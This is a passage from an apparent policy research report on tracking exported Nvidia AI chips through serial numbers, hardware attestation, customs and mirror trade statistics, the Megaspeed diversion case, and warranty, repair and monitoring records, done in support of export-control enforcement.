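|---|---|---|---|
| 1560220011008 | 156 | Week 2, 2020 | 11,008 |
| 1560220012233 | 156 | Week 2, 2020 | 12,233 |
| 1565019031035 | 156 | Week 50, 2019 | 31,035 |
| 1334520030199 | 133 | Week 45, 2020 | 30,199 |
| 0002622210000 | 000 | Week 26, 2022 | 210,000 |
| 0321719078904 | 032 | Week 17, 2019 | 78,904 |

The first four give plausible weeks and years. The fifth comes from an August 2022 reading of an H100, and week 26 of that year fits. But Nvidia cannot have built 210,000 H100s in one week before the chip went on sale, so either the count includes other products or someone edited the number for publication. The last one doesn't fit, because the guide gives its production date as 1 April 2021. The guide also uses the same serial number for both a baseboard and a GPU, so it may be a placeholder. Six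 examples from a manual are thin evidence, but Nvidia probably uses something like the Jetson format for its data-center GPUs.

If the count does restart every week, the simple formula greatly underestimates production. Suppose a factory builds 2,000 boards a week for 50 weeks, or 100,000 in all. The last six digits never exceed 2,000, so an analyst who ignored the dates would estimate about 2,000 boards, one-fiftieth of the true number. An analyst who knew the format could estimate each week's production and add up the weeks, but would need several serial numbers for every week and every manufacturer. Collecting five for each of 50 weeks from three manufacturers would take 750 numbers instead of 20. And if one count covers gaming cards as well as AI chips, the total will include both.

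Random sampling is an even less realistic assumption. Outsiders mostly see serial numbers in photographs of second-hand goods, in court papers or in manuals, and these over-represent chips that someone has resold or seized. If a maker numbers its boards in one sequence of 100,000 and the newest 30,000 have not yet reached the second-hand market, the estimate will be near 70,000, however many listings the analyst collects. Chips from the same server are also not independent samples, so an analyst may learn little more from eight of their serial numbers than from one or two. Of the three GPUs that the guide shows in one machine, two seem to come from the same week and have numbers only 1,225 apart.

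The method would add nothing for a government that can demand Nvidia's own list. It might be worth trying on Huawei, since American officials cannot demand its files. An analyst would first have to learn how Huawei numbers its boards.

### Identifying a chip and locating it

A serial number identifies a chip but does not show where the chip is. The joined lists add a delivery address, but that only shows where the chip was on the day it was delivered, perhaps three years ago. To locate the chip now, someone has to read its number at a known place, or the number has to turn up in a later record, such as a request for a replacement part.

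Smugglers have reportedly got past serial-number checks at some sites. The joined lists make site visits more useful because inspectors know which serial numbers to expect. Without the lists, an inspector would have trouble telling the right chips from other genuine ones.

An inspector with access to the software can also compare a chip's history with the owner's account. Nvidia's chips record the total time that the driver, the software that operates the GPU, has been loaded. A chip that has run almost continuously for two years should show about 17,500 hours. A total of 300 hours would need explaining, though the reason could be innocent, such as a data center that waited a long time for power. A normal total would not prove much, since the chip could have run for those hours in another building.

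### A printed label and a cryptographic identity

A company cannot prove that it still has its chips by sending a government a list of their serial numbers, because anyone with the old delivery papers could write the same list. The key in an H100's fuses allows a stronger test, because the secret part never has to leave the chip.

To test a chip, the checker sends it a random number. The chip returns a signed report that includes the number, which shows that the report is new. The checker then confirms that Nvidia issued the chip's certificate and has not revoked it. Nvidia runs an online service that does the whole check. A site without an internet connection can do the check locally, but its information on revoked certificates may be out of date.

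Nvidia therefore already holds something close to a register of these chips from manufacture. It keeps the public half of each H100's key to issue the chip's certificate, and it runs a public web service that provides certificates for its devices. If Nvidia also recorded which module serial number goes with which key, investigators could link a chip's signed answer directly to a build record and a first customer. Nvidia also installs a key in some of its switch trays, the units that connect a rack's chips. It issues the trays' certificates through separate authorities for each manufacturing facility, so a certificate might help show where a tray was made.

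The stronger test needs more from the owner:

| Check | What the owner must do | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a label | Let an inspector in, and perhaps stop and open the server | A label with the expected number is there |
| Reading the number by software | Keep the server powered and provide a login or a report | The software reports the expected number |
| Checking the key | Keep the chip running, install suitable software and pass on its signed answer | A genuine chip with that key is running somewhere |

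Checking the key can interrupt the owner's work. The H100's security features for confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from the cloud company, are off by default. Turning them on requires resetting the chip, and they work only with certain processors and software versions. An owner with 10,000 H100s might reasonably agree to test a few hundred at a time, but not to stop all of them at once.

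A signed answer shows that a particular chip is running and that its operator can exchange messages with it, but it doesn't show where the chip is. The chip could be in a different country from the one the operator names. An inspector who runs the test on site and controls the server's connections can be much more confident about which building the chip is in than someone who receives the answer by email.

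Nvidia designed the key to let cloud customers check the hardware they rent, not to find chips that owners want to hide. In its study of a chip register, Convergence Analysis judged that extra security features would be hard to add to chips and that owners could probably get around them. The H100 already has its key, but an owner can defeat any remote check by not responding, and a chip that doesn't respond could also be broken, switched off or in storage. The build record would still show who first received the chip.

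## Tracing chips across borders with customs data

If a server maker refuses to share its build records, customs declarations offer another way to follow its servers abroad. National trade statistics are totals of these declarations, such as the monthly value of all servers sent from Taiwan to Malaysia, and don't name companies. Shipment records cover single consignments and usually name the supplier and the consignee, the party due to receive the goods.

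Nearly every country publishes trade totals. Records of individual shipments are available for fewer countries, because vendors can only sell what a country releases or what they can collect some other way. ImportGenius sells Malaysian import records, and Big Trade Data has compiled Malaysian and Indonesian ones. Investigators have also used records from Vietnam and India. None of the published investigations seems to use China's own shipment records, so most of what outsiders know about deliveries there comes from the exporting side. American export filings, however, are confidential.

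An invented import record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 14 March 2025 |
| Consignee | Cedar Cloud, Johor |
| Supplier | Alder Servers, Taipei |
| Customs code | 8471.50 |
| Description | GPU server, HGX H100, 8 GPU |
| Quantity and weight | 40 units, 5,200 kg |
| Declared value | $10,880,000 |

The description gives the number of chips, 40 × 8 = 320. The value supports that count because it works out to $34,000 per chip, which matches SemiAnalysis's estimate for an H100 in a complete server. If the description had read "computer parts, 1 lot", an analyst could not have counted the chips, but a value of about $2,100 per kilogram would still have looked unusually high for ordinary computer parts.

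### Why no customs code isolates AI chips

Most countries classify goods with the Harmonized System, or HS, and the first six digits of an HS code mean the same thing in all of them. AI hardware can fall under several codes:

| HS code | What it covers | AI hardware likely to be there | What else is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Complete servers | Ordinary servers, desktop computers |
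| 8471.80 | Other computer units | GPU cards and boards | Gaming cards, adapters |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts | Modules, baseboards, trays | Memory, motherboards, cases |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Loose packages | Processors for phones and cars |

World Trade Atlas, a trade-data site, warns that customs codes like these cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. The same hardware can also fall under different codes, because one exporter could declare a 72-chip rack as a single system while another declares it as trays and parts.

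Looking only at the customs code for processors would give a misleading picture of where AI chips go. Hong Kong imported $61.2 billion of processors in 2023 and the United States only $14.8 billion, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*. The gap arises because Hong Kong re-exports so much and because most chips enter the United States inside other products. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calculates that the United States ought to import about 15% of the world's chips to meet its needs, but the country reports only 3% of world chip imports.

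Following servers as well as chips fixes that problem but creates a risk of double counting, because the same chip can cross several borders. Mexico's server imports from Taiwan have reached $28.4 billion, according to S&P Global (2026), and Mexico has also become a large exporter of servers. An analyst who added Mexico's imports to American imports from Mexico would count many chips twice.

Epoch AI has used customs records to estimate where the world's AI computing power ends up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. Some misclassified servers hardly affect estimates at that scale, but they are a serious problem for someone looking for 5,000 particular chips.

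### What a search of the descriptions finds

Shipment records have a free-text description, so an investigator can search them for "H100" or "A100". All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, found six shipments of these two models, worth $642,060 in total, from Vietnam and Malaysia to two Chinese companies. Some went from Etron Vietnam to Suzhou Etron in China in July and October 2024.

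In a larger search, C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or roughly 450 chips at $30,000 each. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, a single Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of the hardware on one day in March 2025. About two-thirds of the total value therefore depends on that day's records.

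Some of those records are of poor quality. Several high-value shipments had suspiciously round import values and no weight, freight or insurance figures. Chips might also be sent from Taiwan to Vietnam for an innocent reason, since Vietnam has facilities that test chips. Testing would not explain why the chips then went to Hong Kong buyers instead of returning to the supplier, though some of those buyers might have had licenses or exceptions that do not appear in the trade records.

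C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips that the documents named. That seems right, since a careful smuggler who expected customs forms to be read would not write "Nvidia H100" on one.

### Servers declared as components

On 5 June 2026, Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers with AI chips in the free-trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. Someone had flown them in, declared them as "computer components" and planned to send them on to another Asian country without the required Malaysian permit, according to *Customs Department Seizes RM52.9 Million In AI Chips At KLIA*, a report on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. In October, officers at the same airport found 30 more servers, declared as electric components. AP's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that officials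 link both shipments to one syndicate and five attempted smuggling operations.

The declared descriptions hid what the goods were, but the values officials gave later are informative. The third row of this table comes from a US indictment of a computer supplier, described in Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The supplier has not been convicted.

| Shipment | Servers | Value | Value per server | Per chip, if eight in each |
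|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seized in June 2026 | 72 | about $13 million | $181,000 | $23,000 |
| Seized in October 2026 | 30 | about $12.1 million | $403,000 | $50,000 |
| Sent to Kuala Lumpur, per the indictment | 27 | about $7.6 million | $281,000 | $35,000 |

The servers in the indictment are priced about as expected for H100 or H200 servers, and the October servers look more like Blackwells. The June servers seem cheap for H100s. They may have held older chips or fewer of them, or the value given for them may be too low. Officials have not named the chips in either seizure.

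A search of customs descriptions for Nvidia's product names would have missed both seized shipments. A search for implausibly expensive "components" might have caught them if the smugglers had declared the true value and an import record existed. Goods held in a free-trade zone between flights may never get an ordinary import declaration.

### How much air freight is missing

Costly servers usually travel by air, since a company that has paid millions of dollars for a rack doesn't want to wait a month for it to arrive by sea. This makes American shipment data nearly useless for finding them. The law makes ocean cargo manifests public, and vendors sell them, but in 2020 a federal appeals court ruled against vendors that wanted aircraft manifests too.

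Malaysian, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Indian data are more promising because they come largely from customs declarations, which importers must file whether goods arrive by air, sea or road. But vendors' files may have gaps, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much of the AI server trade they miss. An analyst could estimate this by adding up a vendor's records for one tariff code, route and month and comparing the sum with the official total. If the records came to $1.9 billion and the official total was $2.7 billion, the vendor would have about 70% of the declared trade by value. Both figures would omit undeclared goods and goods declared under another code.

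### The surge from Taiwan to Malaysia

In early 2025, Taiwan's trade statistics became a popular source of evidence on smuggling. Malaysia imported $1.12 billion of GPUs from Taiwan in January, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. The figure reached $2.74 billion in April, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), which relied on a social-media user's reading of the official data. Imports from January to April totaled $6.45 billion, more than the $4.88 billion for all of 2024.

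If everything shipped in April had been AI servers at $35,000 to $49,000 per chip, the month's imports would have contained 56,000 to 78,000 chips. That price range runs roughly from an H100 in a server to a Blackwell in a rack. But the label "GPU imports" is more precise than customs codes allow, and the published figures conflict. Tom's Hardware put Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia at $1.87 billion for March 2025, while TrendForce gave $2.40 billion for the same month, citing the same Taiwanese agency. They may have used different codes, or the agency may have revised its numbers.

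The surge has two obvious legal explanations. Malaysia was building data centers quickly, and buyers had reason to stock up before the planned US AI Diffusion Rule could limit their chip imports. US officials were still worried enough to ask Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Malaysia's trade minister told the *Financial Times* in March 2025, in remarks carried by Fortune (2025). The statistics alone cannot show whether chips were being smuggled through Malaysia, because they record the arrival of a server that stays in Johor the same way as one that leaves for Shenzhen a week later.

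The next few months may show how much of the trade is AI hardware. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the American rule of November 2026. If the partners comply and Taiwan's exports to Malaysia fall by, for example, 80%, most of the recent trade was probably Nvidia servers.

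### Mirror statistics

China's record of what it imports from Malaysia ought to resemble Malaysia's record of what it exports to China. Comparing the two is called using mirror statistics. Isabel Juniewicz did this for servers in an analysis that Epoch AI published in September 2026. For 2024 and 2025 combined, Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of imports and Malaysia only $0.6 billion of exports:

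*gap = $3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion*

*$3.2 billion ÷ $49,000 = about 65,000 chips*

*$3.2 billion ÷ $35,000 = about 91,000 chips*

A smuggler's incentives could easily produce such a gap. The company shipping the servers out of Malaysia has to hide them because of American rules and, since July 2025, Malaysian ones too. The Chinese importer has less reason to hide them. China discourages purchases of American AI chips, but Tom's Hardware notes that its authorities often overlook gray-market imports. The importer may therefore declare the servers honestly to avoid trouble with Chinese customs.

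Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with $3 billion of smuggled chips. Several other things could contribute to it.

**Valuation.** Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values exclude them. The effect is small for goods this expensive. Even if freight and insurance added 5%, removing them would lower China's figure by only about $180 million. A reseller's markup could affect the chip count more. If Chinese importers declared prices 30% above normal, the gap would correspond to 50,000 to 70,000 chips.

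Indirect sales are probably the best innocent explanation for the gap. China generally records imports by country of origin, meaning where the goods were made, while exporting countries record the destination they know about. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, who resells them in Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia, without either country misreporting. This explanation is easy to test against Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore. If those are far below $3.2 billion, indirect sales cannot account for the gap.

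The origin rule is also a problem for the smuggling explanation. A server built in Taiwan that only passed through Malaysia should appear in China's statistics as Taiwanese. It would count as Malaysian only if the importer declared it that way, by mistake or on purpose, or if it underwent enough assembly in Malaysia to change its origin.

Countries usually leave goods that only pass through out of their trade statistics. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said that servers bought by companies under investigation went through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Servers that passed through Malaysia in the same way would be missing from its export figures. That would explain why the statistics disagree, but it wouldn't make the trade legitimate if the servers contained restricted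 chips.

The exporter and importer might declare the same goods under different codes. For example, an exporter who honestly ships a rack in pieces might declare parts, while the importer might declare a server. The seized shipments show that smugglers do this deliberately. In either case, Malaysia should report more exports of parts to China than China reports importing from Malaysia, so the statistics for HS 8473.30 would be worth checking.

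**Ordinary servers.** The customs code for servers also covers those without AI chips. Every $1 billion of ordinary servers in the gap would remove 20,000 to 29,000 chips from the estimate. But ordinary servers are legal to sell to most Chinese buyers, so exporters would have little reason to leave them out of their declarations. They could account for much of the gap only if another explanation, such as sales through Hong Kong, also applied. Values per unit would help here too, because an average of $250,000 per server would be hard to explain with ordinary machines.

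The gap is therefore decent evidence that a lot of server trade between the two countries took an indirect or undeclared route, but much weaker evidence for any particular number of chips. It is also not an upper limit, because it leaves out chips that both sides hid and chips that an importer declared as coming from somewhere else.

The $3.2 billion gap is about 240 times the value of the shipments that C4ADS found by name, even though C4ADS also covered Vietnam and India. Either the descriptions conceal nearly all of the trade, or much of the $3.2 billion isn't restricted chips, or both. Taiwan reported $11.3 billion in GPU exports to Malaysia from January 2024 to April 2025. If the whole gap consisted of servers from Taiwan, it would equal 28% of that flow, and a smaller share once the rest of 2025 is included. So even if smuggling explains the whole gap, most of the hardware either stayed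 in Malaysia or left by some other route.

### Megaspeed

The best-known use of shipment records concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centers and brings in its own servers. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used Malaysian records from ImportGenius to show that the subsidiary had quickly bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. Because import records name the supplier, the *Times* could also show that most of the chips came from the American branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions.

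Bloomberg later reported a larger total, according to a summary of its investigation by the crypto exchange MEXC. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data showed that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 GPUs from its launch through November 2025. More than half of the hardware was from the Blackwell generation. The average is about $33,800 per GPU, which is a bit low for that mix but not implausible, particularly if some of the hardware arrived as boards without servers.

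Nvidia's site checks reportedly found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs, although that figure is much less well documented publicly than the import total. Epoch AI, summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, says only that Megaspeed seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it had imported. If the 86,000 figure and the import total are both right, about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports, were somewhere else.

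Unlike the site checks, the import total did not require Megaspeed's cooperation. Without the customs records, there would have been nothing to compare the 86,000 figure with.

### Could 50,000 chips be missing for innocent reasons?

The prices make it unlikely that somebody counted Blackwell dies instead of packages, though that would be the simplest explanation. If half of the 136,000 were Blackwell dies at $24,500 each (half the price of an expensive package) and the rest were Hoppers at $34,000, the total would be just under $4 billion, but the records show at least $4.6 billion. A larger share of Blackwells would make the calculated total even lower.

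Timing could explain part of the gap, because a check in mid-2025 would miss later arrivals. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia hardware after the point in 2025 when Nvidia says it cut the company off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At $35,000 to $49,000 each, that is 16,000 to 22,000 GPUs, less than half of the 50,000. Chips could also have been in warehouses, in transit between sites, or in Indonesian data centers that Nvidia's staff did not visit. A full inventory would settle most of this, and in November 2026 Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to do one (The Business Times, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). That inventory also depends on the owner's cooperation.

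Another possibility is that the chips went to China. The Information, a technology news site, alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed and Speedmatrix had moved about 240,000 H100s, H200s and A100s there, worth at least $7.5 billion. Outlook India reports that Reuters could not verify this. The customs records don't confirm it either. If more than half of Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs were Blackwells, fewer than 68,000 were the older models The Information described. Most of the 240,000 would have had to come through other companies or shipments missing from these records.

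### What Megaspeed, Nvidia and the governments say

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says its operations comply with all applicable laws, including US export controls. According to Crypto News Navigator, when Bloomberg published its findings, an Nvidia spokesperson said Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS, however, found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

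Nvidia had an interest in the sales being legal, so it was not a neutral checker. The Business Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia's general counsel called the official in charge of US export controls about the Megaspeed case in 2025. It is unclear whether he asked for anything. Nvidia says it consults officials to answer their questions and provide information.

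The Commerce Department opened its investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). American agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed the same month. The Justice Department then took over with a criminal investigation and, in late 2025, asked BIS to pause its own work. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that BIS had made no progress since.

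Customs records show that the "no sell" list didn't stop the supply. The Business Times found a record of an Nvidia baseboard shipment reaching Speedmatrix on 18 November 2025, five months after the listing. The listing covered Nvidia's sales, but server makers and resellers may still have had stock or orders to fulfill.

The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, on 23 November 2026. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed and six people over whether servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang committed an offense. Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether any of Speedmatrix's chips left the country, and says it has never cleared the company.

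Reuters has since obtained Megaspeed's internal records, which list $13.3 billion of contracts for Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025. This total is $8.7 billion higher than the one in the customs records, but the difference doesn't measure what customs missed. The contracts include customer deposits, loans and data-center agreements, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, and the same hardware could appear as both a customer's order and a purchase from a supplier. The internal records don't show any hardware reaching China. According to them, Apex agreed to pay $1.52 billion for computing power from 440 Blackwell systems. That comes to $3.45 million per system, the price of a 72-chip rack, so the order probably involved almost 32,000 chips.

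### A country, a consignee and a building

An import record is good evidence that goods entered a country on a certain date, but poor evidence that they are still there. Even if officials subtract recorded exports, the result still counts every chip that left under a false description. For example, if a country imported 100,000 AI chips and recorded exports of 10,000, the result is 90,000 whether smugglers took out none or 30,000.

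A consignee's name can be more useful than the country because it gives investigators someone to question, but it doesn't always identify the owner. The consignee may be a broker, a freight company or a shell firm, and a large cloud company may import through several subsidiaries. Speedmatrix was an unusually easy case because it imported servers under its own name for its own use, and company registers linked it to Megaspeed.

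Customs records rarely identify the building that houses the chips, because the address on a declaration is often an office. When reporters from The Business Times visited Speedmatrix's address in Johor in November 2026, they found a unit with no visible activity in a commercial development. The company's servers were supposed to be in rented data centers elsewhere. To locate the chips, an investigator would need the carrier's delivery papers, the data center's tenancy records or an inspection.

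Other records can help trace chips where customs data stop. In a recent case, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data center, and Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, traced its serial numbers to a Malaysian customer. Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack legally as a sample in late 2025, with export permits and a signed promise not to resell it to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post. Even complete Malaysian import records would have placed the chips in Malaysia, but financing documents connected the rack to the Shanghai site.

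After Gigabyte's announcement, Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers. His government already receives a declaration for every legal server import, but it has no separate customs code for servers with AI chips, and importers have not needed a permit that would identify those servers.

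## Warranty, repair, resale and retirement

If a chip breaks after it reaches a data center, its operator may ask the manufacturer for a replacement. The manufacturer will want to know which part failed, who owns it and where to send the new one. The repair file is one of the few records outside the owner's control that can be more recent than the original delivery.

### What a support registration records

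Nvidia's most detailed support records are probably those for its DGX line, the complete servers it sells under its own name. When a customer buys support, Nvidia issues an entitlement that lists the customer's account, the product, the start and end dates and, where applicable, the serial number. DGX customers can also use Nvidia's support portal to download a list of the serial numbers and network addresses of a system's parts, so Nvidia evidently has something close to a build record for these machines.

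Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) requires DGX buyers to buy a support plan with the machine. If the machine has more than four GPUs, they must also buy installation, which may require them to describe the site on a survey form. Registering the machine is a separate step. Nvidia can refuse service to an owner who skips it, but this doesn't affect an owner who never needs service.

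Most H100s are not in DGX servers, so their records depend on the server maker. Supermicro starts its warranty on the invoice date and asks for the invoice number and serial number only when a customer wants to return a product. Dell invites owners to register changes. The enterprise product form in its *Multiple Product Transfer* asks for a company name, the server's serial number, the new owner's email address and the countries the server is moving from and to.

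| | Nvidia DGX | Supermicro | Dell |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the owner sells the machine | Support ends | Warranty ends, since it covers only the original purchaser | New owner can register and get support |
| If the owner moves the machine | Customer must tell Nvidia | Warranty terms set no duty to report | Dell asks owners to register a permanent move to another country |

Dell's approach is better for tracing resold servers because the buyer benefits from registering. The buyer also has to know the previous owner's name and zip code, which links the two owners in one file. Someone who buys a used DGX has little reason to contact Nvidia, and the seller may prefer not to mention the sale.

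Coverage also runs out, and although the warranty file may survive after that, nobody has a reason to update it. Nvidia includes three years of support with a new DGX and sells longer terms and renewals. Renewals stop when a product reaches the end of its service life, usually five years after Nvidia stops selling it, according to Nvidia's *References and Guidelines*. Supermicro's standard warranty for GPU servers covers labor for three years but parts for only one. If Supermicro invoiced an H100 server in June 2023, free parts ended in June 2024 and free labor in June 2026.

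### What a returned part shows

A DGX customer with a failed GPU opens a support case. Once an engineer confirms the fault, Nvidia ships a replacement, often before the old part comes back. The customer must then hand the old part to a carrier within ten days or pay for the new one. The case file should therefore link the failed part's serial number to a date, a customer and a delivery address.

The delivery address is the most useful of these for locating chips. A customer with a failed server wants the replacement part sent to the people who will install it, and Nvidia needs a correct address to meet its next-business-day deadline. If an invoice shows that a server went to Dublin in 2023 and a replacement part goes to Kuala Lumpur in 2025, the discrepancy is worth investigating. But the owner may have moved the server openly, or a repair contractor may receive all its parts at one office.

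One return can also reveal the location of chips that still work. In its 2023 guide *RMA Process*, Nvidia asks customers to attach a log that describes the whole server, including information from nvidia-smi. That tool can list every GPU in the machine, and an example in Dell's *PowerEdge* support article comes from a server with ten. A log sent in for one failed H100 in an eight-GPU server could identify the other seven.

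Suppose an owner has 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers and returns 5% of the chips each year. If failures are random, the share of servers with at least one return in a year is:

*1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%*

That is about 420 servers holding 3,400 chips, although only 500 chips came back. Over three years the share of servers affected rises to 71%. Real faults often cluster in bad batches or hot racks, so the true share would be lower, but the affected servers could still hold several times as many chips as were returned.

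Replacements can also distort a count. Nvidia earns nothing from a free replacement, so estimates based on revenue leave it out, but a list of every module Nvidia shipped includes it. If Nvidia sells 1,000 modules and replaces 50, the list has 1,050 serial numbers for 1,000 working modules. Nvidia may also use refurbished parts for repairs, so one customer's returned module could later appear in another customer's server.

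### Owners who leave no trace

A large cloud company can keep its own spares and have its own technicians fit them. If it returns failed parts in bulk, the return address will probably be a depot rather than the site where the parts were used. If it repairs or scraps them itself, the manufacturer may never learn that they failed. Repair files are therefore least informative about the biggest fleets, though the owners of those fleets are easy to identify from sales records.

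Most second-hand buyers don't appear in warranty records because the coverage ended when the machine was resold. Supermicro also voids its warranty if anyone else has repaired the machine or removed its identification markings. A smuggler who scrapes off a serial number therefore loses the warranty, which probably matters little if they never planned to use it.

Holders of diverted chips have the strongest reason to avoid the manufacturer. They could send a failed part to a cooperative company in another country and have it make the warranty claim, but the claim record would then show that company's address instead of the holder's.

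A lack of warranty returns can be a clue that a customer no longer has its chips. At a return rate of 5% a year, a customer with 2,000 chips under warranty would send back about 300 in three years. If it sent back none, the chips might be gone, or the customer might be repairing them itself. Nvidia could check its own records for such gaps and ask the few customers involved to explain them.

### Repair shops in China

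A repair trade has developed in China because some Nvidia chips there cannot go back to Nvidia. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, cites two Shenzhen repair companies that said they were among around a dozen small companies repairing advanced Nvidia chips. They said they mostly fixed H100s, which the United States barred from China before the chip went on sale, along with A100s and others. One could repair up to 500 AI chips a month and the other up to 200. The larger one had a test room with space for 256 servers.

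If each chip needs a repair every so many years, the number of repairs gives a rough idea of the stock behind them:

*chips in use = repairs per year × years between repairs*

At full capacity, the two companies would repair 8,400 chips a year. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, so those repairs would imply a stock of 17,000 to 42,000 chips. If all twelve companies averaged 200 repairs a month, the implied stock would be 58,000 to 144,000 chips.

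These are weak estimates. "Up to 500" is a capacity claimed by a company advertising its services, and actual repairs may be far fewer. But many H100s in China were probably too new in mid-2025 to have failed, and some owners must have repaired their own. The totals also mix legal and illegal imports, because the earliest A100s were legal to sell there. Still, a company would be unlikely to set up a business around H100 repairs if only a few hundred chips had been smuggled.

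Nvidia says that only it and its authorized partners can provide the service customers need, and that using restricted products without such support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The economic part is hard to believe given what repairs cost. One of the repair companies charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, and the other charged about 10% of the chip's original price, which an owner will usually pay to get an H100 working again.

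### What monitoring software reports

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, can provide more current information than a repair file. A small program that the owner installs on each server sends Nvidia an inventory of the chips and their temperatures, power use and errors. The service groups servers by site and is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which relays a Reuters report, the service can also estimate a chip's location from how long signals take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. The estimate is said to be about as accurate as looking up an internet address, which might be enough to identify a country but not a building.

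Fleet Intelligence covers older chips poorly. It doesn't support the A100 at all. It supports the H100, but the cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and unaltered works only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. For the millions of Hopper chips, including the H100, Nvidia has to trust a report from software that runs on the owner's machine. Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can see what it collects, and a dishonest owner could presumably write a version that reports chips the owner no longer has.

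All of this depends on the owner's cooperation. Nvidia described the software as opt-in when it announced it in December 2025, and said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology. Even if Nvidia requires some cloud companies to run the software as a condition of sale, they could switch it off once they had the chips, though Nvidia would notice and could refuse to sell them more.

### How often chips fail

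The number of chips still running depends partly on how many have failed, and the published evidence on that is thin. Epoch AI relied on two records from very different systems. In the Titan supercomputer, 18,688 older Nvidia GPUs had on average one failure per GPU every 2.9 years. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, it reported 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days:

*16,384 × 54 ÷ 268 = about 3,300 days, or 9 years, per failure*

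That is equivalent to about 11 failures a year for every 100 chips. But many of these chips would have worked again after a restart or a repair, so both records understate how long chips last. Neither record covers more than 54 days of an H100's life, which is too short to show how the chips will do in their fifth year.

Accounting periods are a poor substitute for failure data. Companies spread the cost of servers over their expected useful life, and they disagree about how long that is. From January 2025, Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. These decisions affect reported profits, so companies don't base them on engineering alone. A server can also keep working after its book value reaches zero. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, a range that includes these accounting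 periods.

### Resale

Owners also replace chips that still work. By the earlier figures for CoreWeave, a Blackwell needs about 2,080 watts and provides about 2.5 H100e, while an H100 needs 1,472 watts. A data center with a fixed power supply could therefore get about three-quarters more computing power by swapping its H100s for Blackwells.

The old chips are too valuable to scrap. Epoch AI cites anecdotal evidence from before early 2025 that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release, and it assumes that prices fall by 30% a year. At that rate, an H100 that cost $28,200 would sell for about $9,700 after three years. Running it for a year at 1,472 watts uses about 12,900 kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly $1,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so somebody with spare power would probably buy it. Newer resale data could change these figures a lot, but prices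 would have to be far lower before scrapping made sense.

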